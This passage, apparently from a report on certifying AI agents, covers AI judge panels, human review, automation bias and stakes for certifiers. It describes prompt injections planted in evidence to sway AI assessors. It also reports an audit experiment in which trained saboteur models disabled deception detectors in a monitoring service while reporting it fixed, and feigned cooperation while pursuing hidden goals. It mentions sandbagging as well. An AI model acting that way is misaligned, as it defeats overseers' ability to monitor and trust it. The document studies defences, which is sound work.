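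*R* = 1 − (1 − *R*_base)(1 − *ηU*).

Suppose a payment by the purchasing agent scores 0.1 for reach, 0.5 for privileges, 0.7 for irreversibility and 0.2 for data, with *γ* and *λ* at 1. The base score is 0.7. Averaging the three terms would give 0.32 and hide the fact that the money can't be recovered. If *U* is 0.5 and *η* is 0.6, the final score rises to 0.79. An applicant that withholds records therefore gets a stricter assessment, if someone notices that the records are missing.

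A higher score leads to a larger panel, a higher threshold for approval and a stricter limit on the correlation between members. In He and Yu's test, 164 proposals required two members, 147 required four and 89 required seven. The extra members may not add much. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that groups of three AI judges had about 35% less bias than single judges when rating the sentiment and toxicity of texts, but that adding a fourth and fifth judge helped only slightly more. For high-risk cases, a different kind of check may be better than more members. Zhou and Lin, for example, have risky approvals compared with evidence.

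A fixed procedure then ranks eligible models by their past reliability in the relevant field, the variety they would add and the specialist roles they could fill. It adds them to the panel in order, skipping any whose errors correlate too strongly with those of a member already chosen. If the procedure can't complete a panel, the system rejects the proposal or escalates it. Anyone with the same inputs can re-run the procedure and get the same panel, so an operator can't quietly substitute a more lenient one.

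The limit on correlation depends on accurate measurements, and He and Yu had only 30 unsafe cases for calibration. Suppose two members each miss three of the 30. If they have no misses in common, their correlation on those cases is −0.11. With one in common it is 0.26, and with two it is 0.63. A single case could therefore decide whether the pair may serve together. The pool was also small, with only four types of model. The riskiest proposals went to panels of seven, so at least four members of each had to share a model type with another member.

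### Weights, vetoes and signed votes

Each approval is scored by multiplying the member's weight by a confidence score. The weight reflects the member's past reliability. The operator calculates the confidence score from the member's record and the quality of the evidence, because a model's own stated confidence is unreliable. The approval scores must add up to at least the threshold.

Unequal weights can create vetoes that nobody intended. If four members' approvals are worth 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4 and a proposal needs at least 2.0 to pass, only the first member can block it alone, because the other three approvals add up to 1.9. A certifier that publishes its weights should also publish which members can block a certificate alone.

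Evidence for weighting is mixed. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) found clear gains in simulations where judges differed in quality and erred independently. With real judges and shared errors, weighting by accuracy raised the score of Kohli's panel only from 72.0% to 72.2%. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, shows that the best approach also depends on whether the certifier publishes a probability or a yes-or-no verdict. For well-calibrated probabilities, keeping all 174 judges on one benchmark roughly halved the penalty for misplaced confidence compared with keeping the best five. A judge that is right 30% of the time can be as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, since the formula can reverse its votes, but a certifier would struggle to explain to an applicant why an assessor's approval had counted against the application.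 For a yes-or-no verdict, dropping weak judges could still improve accuracy.

Some members have specialist roles, such as security auditor or backup reviewer. If a role is critical to the proposal and the member holding it rejects the proposal with enough confidence, it fails regardless of the other votes.

Every member signs a record of its vote, confidence, reasons, identity and role. The record includes digital fingerprints of the proposal and the evidence, so nobody can attach the vote to a different proposal. The same technique would stop anyone from using a vote on version 4.2 of the purchasing agent to certify version 4.3.

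Finally, panel members can't carry out the changes they vote on. They work in sealed environments with no network connection and no ability to change the infrastructure. A separate program, the execution gate, makes the changes. It first re-runs the selection, verifies the signatures and confirms that the state is still the one the panel examined. If the gate works, no change happens without a valid vote on exactly that change, but He and Yu note that the vote may still be wrong. The nearest equivalent for a certificate would be a bank that checks it before letting the purchasing agent pay.

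### The test on 500 scenarios

He and Yu tested a prototype on 500 invented changes to databases, access rights and systems for running software. They used 100 for calibration and held out 400, of which 250 were safe, 120 unsafe and 30 ambiguous. The main results exclude the ambiguous changes and count five runs of each remaining one.

| Who approved the change | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes refused |
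|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules without AI | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The agent that proposed it | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Panel from one model family | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Full design | 0.3% | 3.1% |
| Full design without diversity | 6.9% | 4.0% |
| Full design without vetoes | 3.7% | 2.6% |
| Full design without confidence weights | 2.1% | 5.8% |
| Full design with generic roles | 14.8% | 15.1% |

The full design passes safe changes at about 320 times the rate of unsafe ones, compared with about 5 times for the agent that reviewed its own proposals. If the ratio of 320 held for AI systems, a certificate from such a panel would be extremely strong evidence of safety.

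He and Yu also simulated more strongly correlated errors by resampling the recorded outcomes. False approvals by the full design rose from 0.1% with uncorrelated failures to 0.8% at a correlation of 0.5, 2.6% at 0.75 and 8.4% at 1. Kohli's correlation of 0.391 would fall in the part of that range where false approvals stayed below 1%. But the simulation set only the correlation between pairs of members, which doesn't determine how often many members fail together.

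### Why the real error rate could be much higher

The 0.3% comes from two false approvals in 600 runs, which covered only 120 different unsafe scenarios. Even a perfect record on 120 independent cases would be compatible with a true rate of up to 2.5%, which would lower the ratio from 320 to about 39. The cases were also not fully independent, because He and Yu generated them from twelve families of templates, such as pruning backups or editing access policies. If a panel that judges one backup case correctly judges them all correctly, the test is closer to twelve cases, and a perfect score on twelve is compatible with a rate of up to 22%.

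He and Yu also wrote and labelled the scenarios. They used fixed rules to determine whether each change would break a stated condition, then checked the labels. A program applying the same rules would have scored almost perfectly without a panel. The result therefore gives little reason to expect a panel to catch dangers that nobody has thought to write down, which are the main reason to want judges. The 30 ambiguous scenarios, which lacked important measurements, were closer to a certifier's daily work.

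The baselines for the full design were also weak. In one, an agent reviewed its own proposal, so it may have repeated the misunderstanding that produced it. The best single model reviewing another agent's proposal would have been a better comparison, since Rao and Callison-Burch found no jury that was significantly better than its best member. In the single-family panel, every member used a compact, fast model, whereas the full design could also draw on two frontier models, so the 21.0% reflects less capable members as well as less variety.

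The last row of the table shows that replacing specialist instructions with generic ones hurt performance more than removing the diversity rules, and made the panel refuse almost five times as many safe changes. Much of the benefit may therefore come from telling each member what to look for. If so, one strong model working through all six specialist roles in turn might do nearly as well and be cheaper, but He and Yu did not test this.

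They only assumed a typical wait of 12 minutes for human review, compared with a few seconds for the panel, and never measured how many unsafe changes people would approve. The test gives decent evidence that roles and vetoes help on problems of this kind, but the 0.3% is not a sound basis for estimating how reliable an AI certifier is.

### Fixed or random selection

If anyone can re-run a selection rule, an applicant can run it in advance. He and Yu's scheme ranks models by reliability first, so the same models will tend to sit on every panel in a field, and a developer could practice against them. Only the tie-breaker involves chance, and it is calculated from the proposal, so an applicant could keep changing a trivial detail until ties were resolved in its favor.

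Choosing the panel at random would make it harder for a developer to rehearse against it. The developer would first seal its submission, and the certifier would then draw the panel using a random number that neither of them controls. Once the number is public, anyone can still re-run the draw. If a developer has rehearsed against five models in a pool of ten, a random panel of three has only an 8% chance of consisting entirely of those models. Random selection helps little with a pool of four, and if models share blind spots, rehearsing against one may be enough.

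A lottery gives up some accuracy, because it may not select the best assessors for a case. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) instead picks, for each case, the three judges with the highest predicted reliability from a pool of ten. When even those three had low predicted reliability, the jury tended to fail. A certifier could use such predictions to identify cases its whole pool is unfit to judge, and assign the other cases by lottery among models that meet a minimum standard.

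The draw should also exclude models from the same family as the system under assessment. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of models judge pairs of answers, 9,312 times in all. No model judged its own answers, but judges still gave their own family about 6.7 percentage points more support than other judges did. The study compared different judges on the same family's answers so that a strong family's deserved wins would not be mistaken for favouritism. Replacing a balanced panel with a less balanced one changed 18.5% of the outcomes. He and Yu's procedure limits similarity between panel members, but not between a member and the proposer.

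### How many vetoes a panel can afford

Each veto holder catches some faults that the others miss but also raises some false alarms. If the false alarms are independent, adding veto holders quickly increases the share of fit systems that are refused.

| Veto holders | 2% false alarms each | 5% each | 10% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| 3 | 6% | 14% | 27% |
| 6 | 11% | 26% | 47% |

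In the market of 900 fit and 100 unfit applicants, a veto holder with a 5% false alarm rate could wrongly refuse 45 fit systems. If the rest of the panel already stops 80 unfit systems and this member catches a quarter of the other 20, its veto prevents five false passes. Nine wrong refusals for each false pass prevented may be acceptable for an agent that controls a power station, but hardly for one that books meeting rooms. He and Yu's scheme limits wrong refusals by reserving vetoes for critical roles and confident rejections. In their test, vetoes raised wrong refusals by only half a percentage point.

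A certifier can also require several objections before rejecting something. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 AI models check feedback that AI models had written on 366 faulty student programs. Most judges approved more than 96% of the sound feedback and caught less than a quarter of the bad. A majority vote caught 19.2% of the bad feedback. Rejecting feedback when at least four judges objected caught 30.9% and still approved 95.5% of the sound feedback. Jain and colleagues needed cases labelled by people to find that four was the best number. *LEXam* (2025) found a similar benefit in marking law exams, where taking the lowest score from five AI judges worked better than using any one of them.

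Vetoes help because AI judges often approve work they should reject. But a veto can't stop a fault that no veto holder is able to detect, and even the best rule in Jain and colleagues' experiment accepted more than two thirds of the bad feedback.

### Evidence that tries to persuade the panel

Assessors have to read material from the applicant or its system, such as logs, documents and transcripts. Any of it may contain text meant to sway an AI reader, including prompt injections aimed at the panel. An outsider could also plant such text, for example in an invoice that the purchasing agent stores. The attacker does not need to bribe or break into an assessor. Every member that reads the file sees the same passage, so members may err together just when someone is trying to deceive them.

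He and Yu's defences put evidence into fixed data fields, mark it as separate from the panel's instructions and give members no power to act. He and Yu also expect a passage written to fool one model to be less likely to fool another. That is plausible, but none of the hazards in their templates involved planted text, so the 0.3% figure is not evidence for or against this. They acknowledge that the risk remains.

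Vetoes give some protection against text planted to win approval, since the text must sway every veto holder. But a competitor could also block a sound system by planting text that provokes a single veto. A certifier could give some members only evidence it collected itself and compare their votes with those of members who read the applicant's files. It should also include manipulated files among its tests with known answers and have somebody investigate any planted text it finds, whoever put it there.

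### A veto that no human can override

*We built a 4-model Council to certify AI agents* (Aetherneum, 2026) describes a small working example of a panel with a veto. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 each score an agent from 0 to 10 on seven criteria without seeing the others' reviews. An agent automatically fails if it scores below 9 for openly declaring that it is an AI. No person can lift that veto, but the agent can go through the whole process again. Aetherneum publishes the reviews, so anyone can read why an agent passed. It calls itself an independent certification body, but by May 2026 it had certified only thirteen agents, all its own.

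The case for this veto is good but limited. Disclosure is a simple requirement, and the evidence for it is usually visible, such as the label on an agent's profile. A rule without exceptions protects the certifier from pressure by valuable clients who want an exception, and applicants know the rule in advance.

However, the veto covers disclosure, on which the models agreed unanimously in the 40 reviews that Aetherneum analysed. They disagreed most about whether an agent's work was real or embellished, with Claude the most sceptical, but the criterion for this carries no veto. One agent passed with three approvals after a technical fault made Claude's review unusable, so the member most likely to object had no say. If a member can block a certificate, the process should wait for its vote. He and Yu's rules ensure this by requiring a valid signature from every member selected.

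Allowing a complete retry also weakens the ban on overrides. If an unfit agent has a 20% chance of avoiding the veto each time, it has a 49% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts. The ban also means that no one can correct a mistaken veto, such as when a model blocks an agent that discloses everything by giving it 8 instead of 9 because of the wording.

An absolute veto makes sense for facts that anyone can check, such as a missing disclosure or a version that does not match the certificate. If the veto rests on a judgment, such as "the safeguards look inadequate", a named person should be able to lift it, but only on new evidence and with published reasons. The original objection should stay on the record. An agent should have to be changed before another attempt at certification, and the certificate should state how many attempts it took.

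## Dividing the work between human and AI assessors

In a scheme run by AI models, people can lift mistaken vetoes, but they can also help earlier, while assessors are still gathering and reading the evidence. Anthropic tested this by having a researcher and an auditing agent work together to find the saboteurs among five models, and they classified all five correctly. In its own report, the agent identified only one of the three saboteurs, although it had collected clear evidence against all of them.

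### Five models, three of them saboteurs

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, began with a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had learned about Anthropic's internal work and used it as one of two harmless models. The other had extra training on documents based on Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

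To make the three saboteurs, the researchers instructed a model to sabotage Anthropic and collected its replies to real requests from inside the company. They then deleted the instruction and the model's private reasoning, and trained the saboteurs on what was left. Two saboteurs were trained on replies from a model told to be subtle, and one of them was also trained on invented documents in which Claude turns against Anthropic after seeing it violate safety. The third was trained on replies from a model told to do as much damage as possible.

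None of the three had been trained to hide what it did. When the third had to repair a crashing service that monitors AI outputs, it made the functions that detect deception return nothing and reported that the service was fixed. Another saboteur refused to release a model without authorisation, but in its private reasoning it mentioned a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic and noted that refusing might build trust.

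Anthropic ran its internal version of Petri, the automated auditor, on all five models with the settings of a real pre-release audit. This produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seed instructions. Samuel Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and wrote that he would try hard to block a broad release. He put it below 50% for the harmless models. One of those had given a clearly false report while acting as a monitor, and he would have followed that up in a real audit.

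### How the averages hid two of them

The agent's summary and average scores pointed clearly to the saboteur trained to do maximum damage. The other two saboteurs scored about the same as the harmless models, and the summary did not identify them. Yet the scores and summaries of individual transcripts had nearly always flagged the sabotage correctly. Treutlein and colleagues explain that the agent lost this evidence when it condensed thousands of transcripts. All five models misbehaved in scattered, erratic ways, so a few cases of deliberate sabotage did not stand out.

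Suppose a judge scores 2,100 transcripts from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most worrying. Nearly all get about 2, but ten show plain sabotage and get a 10. Those ten raise the average by

10 × (10 − 2) / 2,100 ≈ 0.04.

If ordinary scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, the averages of two equally harmless models would typically differ by about that much by chance. But in a list sorted by score, the ten transcripts come first.

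Bowman found most of his evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. The score for bizarre behaviour was particularly useful, so a certifier should sort by several scores, not only the one for the suspected fault. Both human assessors and the judges on an AI panel should read the worst cases in full instead of relying on averages.

Sandbagging, where a model deliberately does slightly worse work than it could, is an exception. Each flaw looks like an honest mistake, so even the worst transcript is weak evidence, and the better evidence is the model's average performance. Treutlein and colleagues have not seen their auditing agents investigate sandbagging effectively with existing tools. A certifier that suspects sandbagging needs performance averages as well as people who read transcripts.

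The experiment is weak evidence about saboteurs that conceal themselves. It had only three saboteurs and one auditor, who was an expert in this task. Tossing a coin for each model would classify all five correctly once in 32 tries, although the incriminating transcripts are much better evidence than the number of correct classifications. The saboteurs also misbehaved in some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic, which made them easier to catch. Some of their admissions came from techniques such as writing the start of a reply for the model to continue, which may work only on models trained this way.

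The harmless models, however, made the agent's job unusually hard because they misbehaved more than Anthropic's released Claude Sonnet 4.5. Against that model, the average scores alone would have exposed all three saboteurs. A human reader may therefore add less when the models being compared are mostly well behaved.

### Which cases people should see

Nobody can read everything, so a certifier has to choose what to put in front of its human assessors.

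| What people review | What they can catch | What they are likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| A random sample of cases | Common errors, including those no AI judge noticed | Rare faults |
| The highest-scoring cases | Rare faults that a judge noticed | Faults that the judge scored as harmless |
| Cases where judges disagree or are unsure | Mistakes on hard or ambiguous cases | Errors that the judges share |
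| Every final decision | Any fault visible in the file | Faults missing from the file, and those a tired or trusting reviewer overlooks |

In the example above, a random sample of 100 transcripts has only a 39% chance of including any of the ten bad ones. Raising that chance to 90% would take about 430 transcripts. Reading from the top of the sorted list is far more efficient, but only if the judge recognised the sabotage. Of the first three methods, only a random sample can show how often a confident, unanimous judge is wrong. A certifier should therefore do both and spend most of the reading time on the worst cases.

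### Escalating when a judge is unsure

The approach in the third row of the table has the most developed theory. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) lets an AI judge decide only when it is sufficiently confident that people would agree with it. The judges in the study compared pairs of texts and picked the better one.

1. The judge imitates several human annotators, using a few examples of each one's past choices. Its confidence depends on how far the imitations agree.
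2. The certifier, or whoever runs the test, picks a target, such as 85% agreement with people. A few hundred cases labelled by people then show how confident the judge must be to meet it, with an allowance for sampling error.
3. Cases below the threshold go to a stronger and more expensive model with its own threshold. If the last model is also unsure, the system gives no verdict.

The first step is necessary because judges are poor at stating their confidence. On one dataset, GPT-4's stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by about 22 percentage points on average, and the imitation method reduced the gap to about 10 points.

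GPT-4 agreed with people 78% of the time when it judged every case in a set of chatbot comparisons. With a target of 85% agreement, a chain of models decided 63% of the cases and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random trials, in line with the 90% that the method guarantees. People would have to judge the other 37% of cases.

The guarantee concerns agreement with people, who can also be wrong, and it assumes that new cases resemble the labelled ones. It held in a test where the labelled and new cases came from different chatbots, but the test included no attempts to fool the judge. People agreed with each other 82% of the time on cases the models left undecided, compared with 90% on the others. Passing an undecided case to a single person may therefore not resolve the uncertainty. If several people disagree about the case, the requirement probably needs clearer wording.

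In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave people the cases where their AI checker's confidence was low. The checker searched the web and judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Gemini were accurate. It judged each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of verdicts that agreed. Online workers took over the 280 sentences where that share was 62% or less.

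| Who judged the sentences | Correct |
|---|---|
| People alone, by majority vote | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with people judging its 280 least certain sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people also seeing the evidence the AI had found | 91.3% |

Dividing the work between the AI and people produced better results than either working alone, even though the people were less accurate than the AI overall. On the 280 uncertain sentences, the people were right 71% of the time, compared with 61% for the AI. The researchers chose the 62% threshold after seeing which values worked best, so the reported gain may be slightly too high.

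But the AI made about 236 errors in all, and only about 111 of them were among the 280 sentences that people reviewed. The other 125, more than half, were in sentences the AI was confident about, so people never saw them and even perfect reviewers could not have corrected them.

### When the judges agree and are wrong

Sending split votes to people has a similar weakness. On Kohli's main set of 1,000 sentence pairs, at least one of the nine judges dissented on 681. People would have to review all 681 to have a chance of correcting about 250 of the panel's 280 errors. The other 29 errors were unanimous, so a review of split votes would miss them.

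Zhou and Lin measured the effect of rechecking a panel's approvals instead of its disagreements. Their procedure, JuryProbe, first tests the panel on false claims. It classifies the panel as high-risk if the judges tend to accept the same false claims and do so unanimously much more often than they would if their errors were independent. The same judges then recheck every claim that a high-risk panel approves, this time using a trusted reference text. The table compares this policy with others on 300 claims, half of them true.

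| Policy | False claims accepted (numbers / names) | True claims accepted (numbers / names) | Judgments made with a reference (numbers / names) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote only | 42.7% / 11.9% | 58.1% / 63.9% | 0 / 0 |
| Check split votes | 20.1% / 3.5% | 76.2% / 84.1% | 420 / 306 |
| Check all approvals | 0% / 0% | 58.1% / 63.9% | 454 / 341 |
| Check every claim | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% | 900 / 900 |

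Checking all approvals took only about 10% more work than checking split votes, but it removed every false acceptance. For claims with altered numbers, checking split votes was barely better than checking claims at random, which left 21.2% of the false ones accepted. Checking split votes did, however, recover many true claims that the majority had rejected. A certifier that mainly wants to avoid false passes should start by checking approvals, and can let refused applicants appeal.

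The judges in this experiment had references that settled each question. Zhou and Lin note that model calls cost almost nothing and that most of the expense comes from obtaining trusted references. Where no reference exists, as with the claim "no hidden goals", a fresh audit or a person who reads the worst transcripts would have to check an approval.

### When human approval becomes a formality

Human approval of every final decision, the last row of the earlier table, seems the safest arrangement. Its main danger is automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as relying too heavily on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. A person who sees nine AI approvals may sign without making their own judgment.

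A randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from GPT-4o, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers put errors into three of the six suggestions. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with unaltered suggestions. Those scores cover all six cases, so the loss on the three with bad advice was probably about twice as large.

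*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an older experiment with a much larger effect. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave readers a reason to trust the rest.

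In the market described earlier, a panel of nine with shared errors passed about 26 of 100 unfit systems. If a certifier's reviewers saw the panel's approvals and did as badly as the inexperienced radiologists did with wrong suggestions, they would stop only about five of those 26. Audits differ too much from mammograms for this to be a forecast, but it shows how little human review could add.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied a task closer to auditing. They had 2,784 online workers check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The workers caught 82% of misspelled numbers and about 77% of numbers from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required applying written rules about which emissions count. All the workers saw AI suggestions, so some of that gap must come from the difficulty of the rules. But certifiers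 need human judgment mostly for these harder questions.

The half of the workers who had to enter the right value whenever they rejected a suggestion rejected fewer suggestions than the other half. A bonus for the most accurate tenth made no difference. Workers who were sceptical of AI caught more errors but also rejected more correct suggestions. Certification forms often ask for detailed reasons only when the reviewer refuses, which makes approval easier. Requiring equally detailed reasons for approval would remove that incentive.

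In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people choose job candidates with the help of simulated AI that favoured particular races. Participants followed the AI's preference up to 90% of the time, according to TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*. The experiment is less relevant here than the 90% figure makes it seem, because the candidates were equally qualified and participants had little reason to overrule any single recommendation. The bias was visible only in the pattern across recommendations, which is one more reason to examine averages as well as individual cases.

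Other evidence suggests that human review can work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with automation bias and four without. All four studies without it tested experts on tasks from their own work, while five of the nine with it used online workers who had no stake in the result. Professional assessors are more like the experts, although the physicians and radiologists were experts too. In court studies reviewed in *Man and machine* (2026), judges often overruled algorithmic recommendations, but only some of them did better than the algorithm, so a high rate of overruling doesn't prove that review is good.

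### Making human review worth its cost

At ten minutes per transcript, reading 2,100 transcripts would take one person 350 hours, or almost nine working weeks. In the fact-checking experiment, having about five people judge each of the 1,918 sentences would take around 400 hours at the rates Jain and colleagues report, and the result would be less accurate than the AI alone. Having people judge only the 280 uncertain sentences, with evidence, would take around 100 hours and give the best result in the study.

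Too much review can also make each review worse. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of faulty cases when reading 20 a day but only 30% when reading 300, and six of the 300 are faulty. A reviewer who reads all 300 would catch about two of the six. If an AI judge can place five of the six among the 20 most worrying cases, a reviewer who reads only those 20 would catch four or five. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that, because people who approve AI agents' actions get tired, safety is greatest when the system escalates only some of the actions to them.

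Some users of such agents have already given up on reviewing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. Requiring approval could mean hundreds of prompts in a session. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), both Anthropic and Perplexity identify this "approval fatigue" as a core vulnerability.

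A certifier is in a better position than an agent's user because it has far fewer certificates to decide on than the user has actions. A person can spend days on each final decision, and that delay matters little when a certificate lasts six months. Fatigue is mainly a problem with the thousands of transcripts behind the decision, where AI judges have to do most of the sorting.

When reviewers see an AI's recommendation also matters. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which people relied less on an AI when they had to decide before seeing its recommendation. This may help explain why participants in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), who identified an object before receiving advice, rarely switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice. The study compared cadets at the American military academy West Point with the general public, and participants made this switch in 9.0% of cases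 in one group and 3.9% in the other.

Reviewers can still use what the AI has found. In the DeepMind experiment, showing people the AI's search results and quotations raised their accuracy from 71% to 79% on sentences the AI judged correctly, and did not lower it on sentences the AI got wrong. When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did worse than unaided people wherever the AI was wrong. In a later round, unaided workers had improved so much with practice that the evidence no longer helped, and showing the full output with verdicts and confidence made them less accurate. A certifier would need to repeat such tests as its staff gain experience.

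This suggests that the reviewer making the final decision on the purchasing agent should see the requirements, the worst transcripts and a random sample, but not the panel's vote until they have recorded a judgment with reasons. They then see the vote and explain any change of mind. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, also recommend rotating reviewers and preserving their skills, because people who only approve an AI's work gradually lose the ability to judge it. Having assessors audit some systems without AI would help preserve those skills.

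The certifier can also test its human reviewers the way it tests its AI auditors, by mixing into their normal work some files on unfit systems that the panel has mistakenly approved. The share of these files that reviewers refuse shows how well human review catches the panel's mistakes. If reviewers refuse only one in five, the certifier shouldn't advertise human approval as an important safeguard.

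## Fees, stakes and penalties for certifiers

Careful assessment costs money, and a certifier that skips part of it usually keeps the whole fee. The best evidence on how to change this comes from pollution audits in India, where researchers altered who chose the auditors, who paid them and who checked their work. Designers of blockchain systems have proposed a harsher method, in which AI assessors pay a deposit in advance and lose it if their judgment turns out to be wrong.

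### Auditors who reported what their clients wanted

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential must submit a yearly audit by an outside firm, which they normally choose and pay themselves. Auditors need a new licence every two years, may audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and can lose their licence for a false report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (some $480) for an audit, and a proper one would have cost around 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

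Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state's pollution regulator. They took 473 plants and picked about half at random for four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
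- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors who came closest to the repeat readings got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system, but near the end of the study the colleges repeated readings at some of them. Auditors had reported 7% of these plants as over the limit for particles in boiler smoke, while the colleges found 59% over it. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new arrangement cut such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement can't be due to using better firms.

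Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Nearly all the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator was most likely to close or cut off from electricity. The share of readings within the limits hardly rose. Honest audits seem to have changed behaviour mainly where a bad result had serious consequences. A developer that can sell its AI system just as easily without a certificate has little reason to fix what an honest auditor finds.

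Because every plant in the new system got all the changes, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the pay had its own effect. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the effect might fade after the two years they studied, for instance if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

### What carries over to AI assessors

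Random assignment and the central pool would transfer most easily to AI-based certification, because they act on companies. Applicants could pay a levy to an accreditor, which would choose a certifier at random and pay it. The developer of the purchasing agent could no longer shop for a certifier whose models are known to be lenient. Random assignment would help less if all the certifiers used the same model.

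AI certifiers paid a flat fee need closer supervision than the auditors in Gujarat did, because it is so easy to do less work in an AI audit. A certifier can run 200 transcripts instead of 2,000, or replace an expensive judge model with a cheap one, and the report may look much the same.

The repeat readings are harder to copy in AI certification. The colleges measured the same pollutants at the same places, typically ten days after the auditor. A second laboratory could do something similar for the purchasing agent by running fresh injection attacks on the same version, but a judgment such as "no hidden goals" does not rest on a measurement that a laboratory could repeat.

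Gujarat's auditors knew how to measure pollution but often misreported it, so better incentives could get them to use a skill they already had. An AI auditor that finds 22% of seeded faults, by contrast, has failed to detect the rest. Better incentives can still help if they lead the certifier to pay for more runs, better tools or a stronger model, but not if no one has yet invented a method for finding the missed faults.

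### How staking and slashing work

A stake is money that a certifier or assessor forfeits if its judgment is later found wrong. This forfeiture is called slashing. Supra's *Threshold AI Oracles* (2025) gives a fairly detailed design for panels of AI agents, which could be applied to certificates. An oracle here is a service that supplies programs on a blockchain, a ledger shared by many computers, with information about events in the outside world.

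1. *Deposit.* Each assessor locks up money, its own or that of outside backers. Weightier questions can require more.
2. *Judgment.* The panel votes and signs the result.
3. *Challenge period.* For a fixed time, anyone may dispute the result.
4. *Ruling.* A new panel examines the question again, perhaps with a higher quorum.
5. *Forfeiture.* If the new panel finds the result wrong, the assessors behind it lose money according to their stakes and how they voted. The challenger can receive a share.

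Supra lets users put stake behind particular agents, which raises those agents' chances of joining a panel. This would be risky for a certifier, because an applicant could use it to favour lenient assessors, much as Gujarat's factories did. Supra also plans random assignment and limits on concentrated stakes, which would reduce the risk but not remove it.

### How large the stake has to be

Suppose a certifier considers passing an applicant without checking it. This saves the cost of the check, *c*. It loses its stake *S* only if the system is unfit, which has probability *u*, and somebody discovers this, which has probability *d*. Skipping the check does not pay if

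*u* × *d* × *S* > *c*.

If 2% of applicants are unfit, a quarter of wrong certificates come to light and a check costs $2,000, a certifier saves money on average by skipping the check unless its stake exceeds $2,000 / (0.02 × 0.25) = $400,000. If the check is a $50,000 audit, the stake must exceed $10 million.

This assumes that an honest check finds every fault. If it finds only a share *h* of them, a careful certifier still sometimes loses its stake, so checking protects less of it. The condition becomes *u* × *h* × *d* × *S* > *c*. The table uses the hit rates from AuditBench and keeps the other figures unchanged.

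| Unfit systems that an honest check catches | Stake must exceed | Honest certifier's average forfeiture per applicant at that stake |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $400,000 | $0 |
| 58% | $690,000 | $1,450 |
| 22% | $1.8 million | $7,100 |

In the last row, a careful certifier would have to charge more than $9,000 for $2,000 worth of work, because most of the fee would cover penalties for faults it had honestly missed. Large stakes therefore suit reliable tests much better than weak ones.

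Locking up the money is also expensive. If it could earn 5% a year elsewhere, tying up $400,000 for a six-month certificate costs $10,000, five times as much as the check. A certifier would prefer to use one deposit for many certificates, but this weakens the deterrent. If a single $400,000 deposit backs 100 certificates, skipping every check saves the certifier $200,000. The chance that at least one wrong certificate is discovered is only 39%, so the expected loss is about $158,000.

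Taking only part of a stake as a penalty causes a related problem. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) analyses it for companies that run AI models for customers and might secretly use a cheaper model than they promised. Each time an audit catches such a company, it loses a fraction of its stake, so it has less to lose next time, while the saving from cheating stays the same. Shang and colleagues calculated that the three existing designs they examined all make cheating unprofitable in a single round but profitable over many, by about 1.5% to 8% of honest income. In their model, taking the whole stake after one offence removes this profit. A certification scheme could also require a certifier to restore its full deposit before issuing another certificate.

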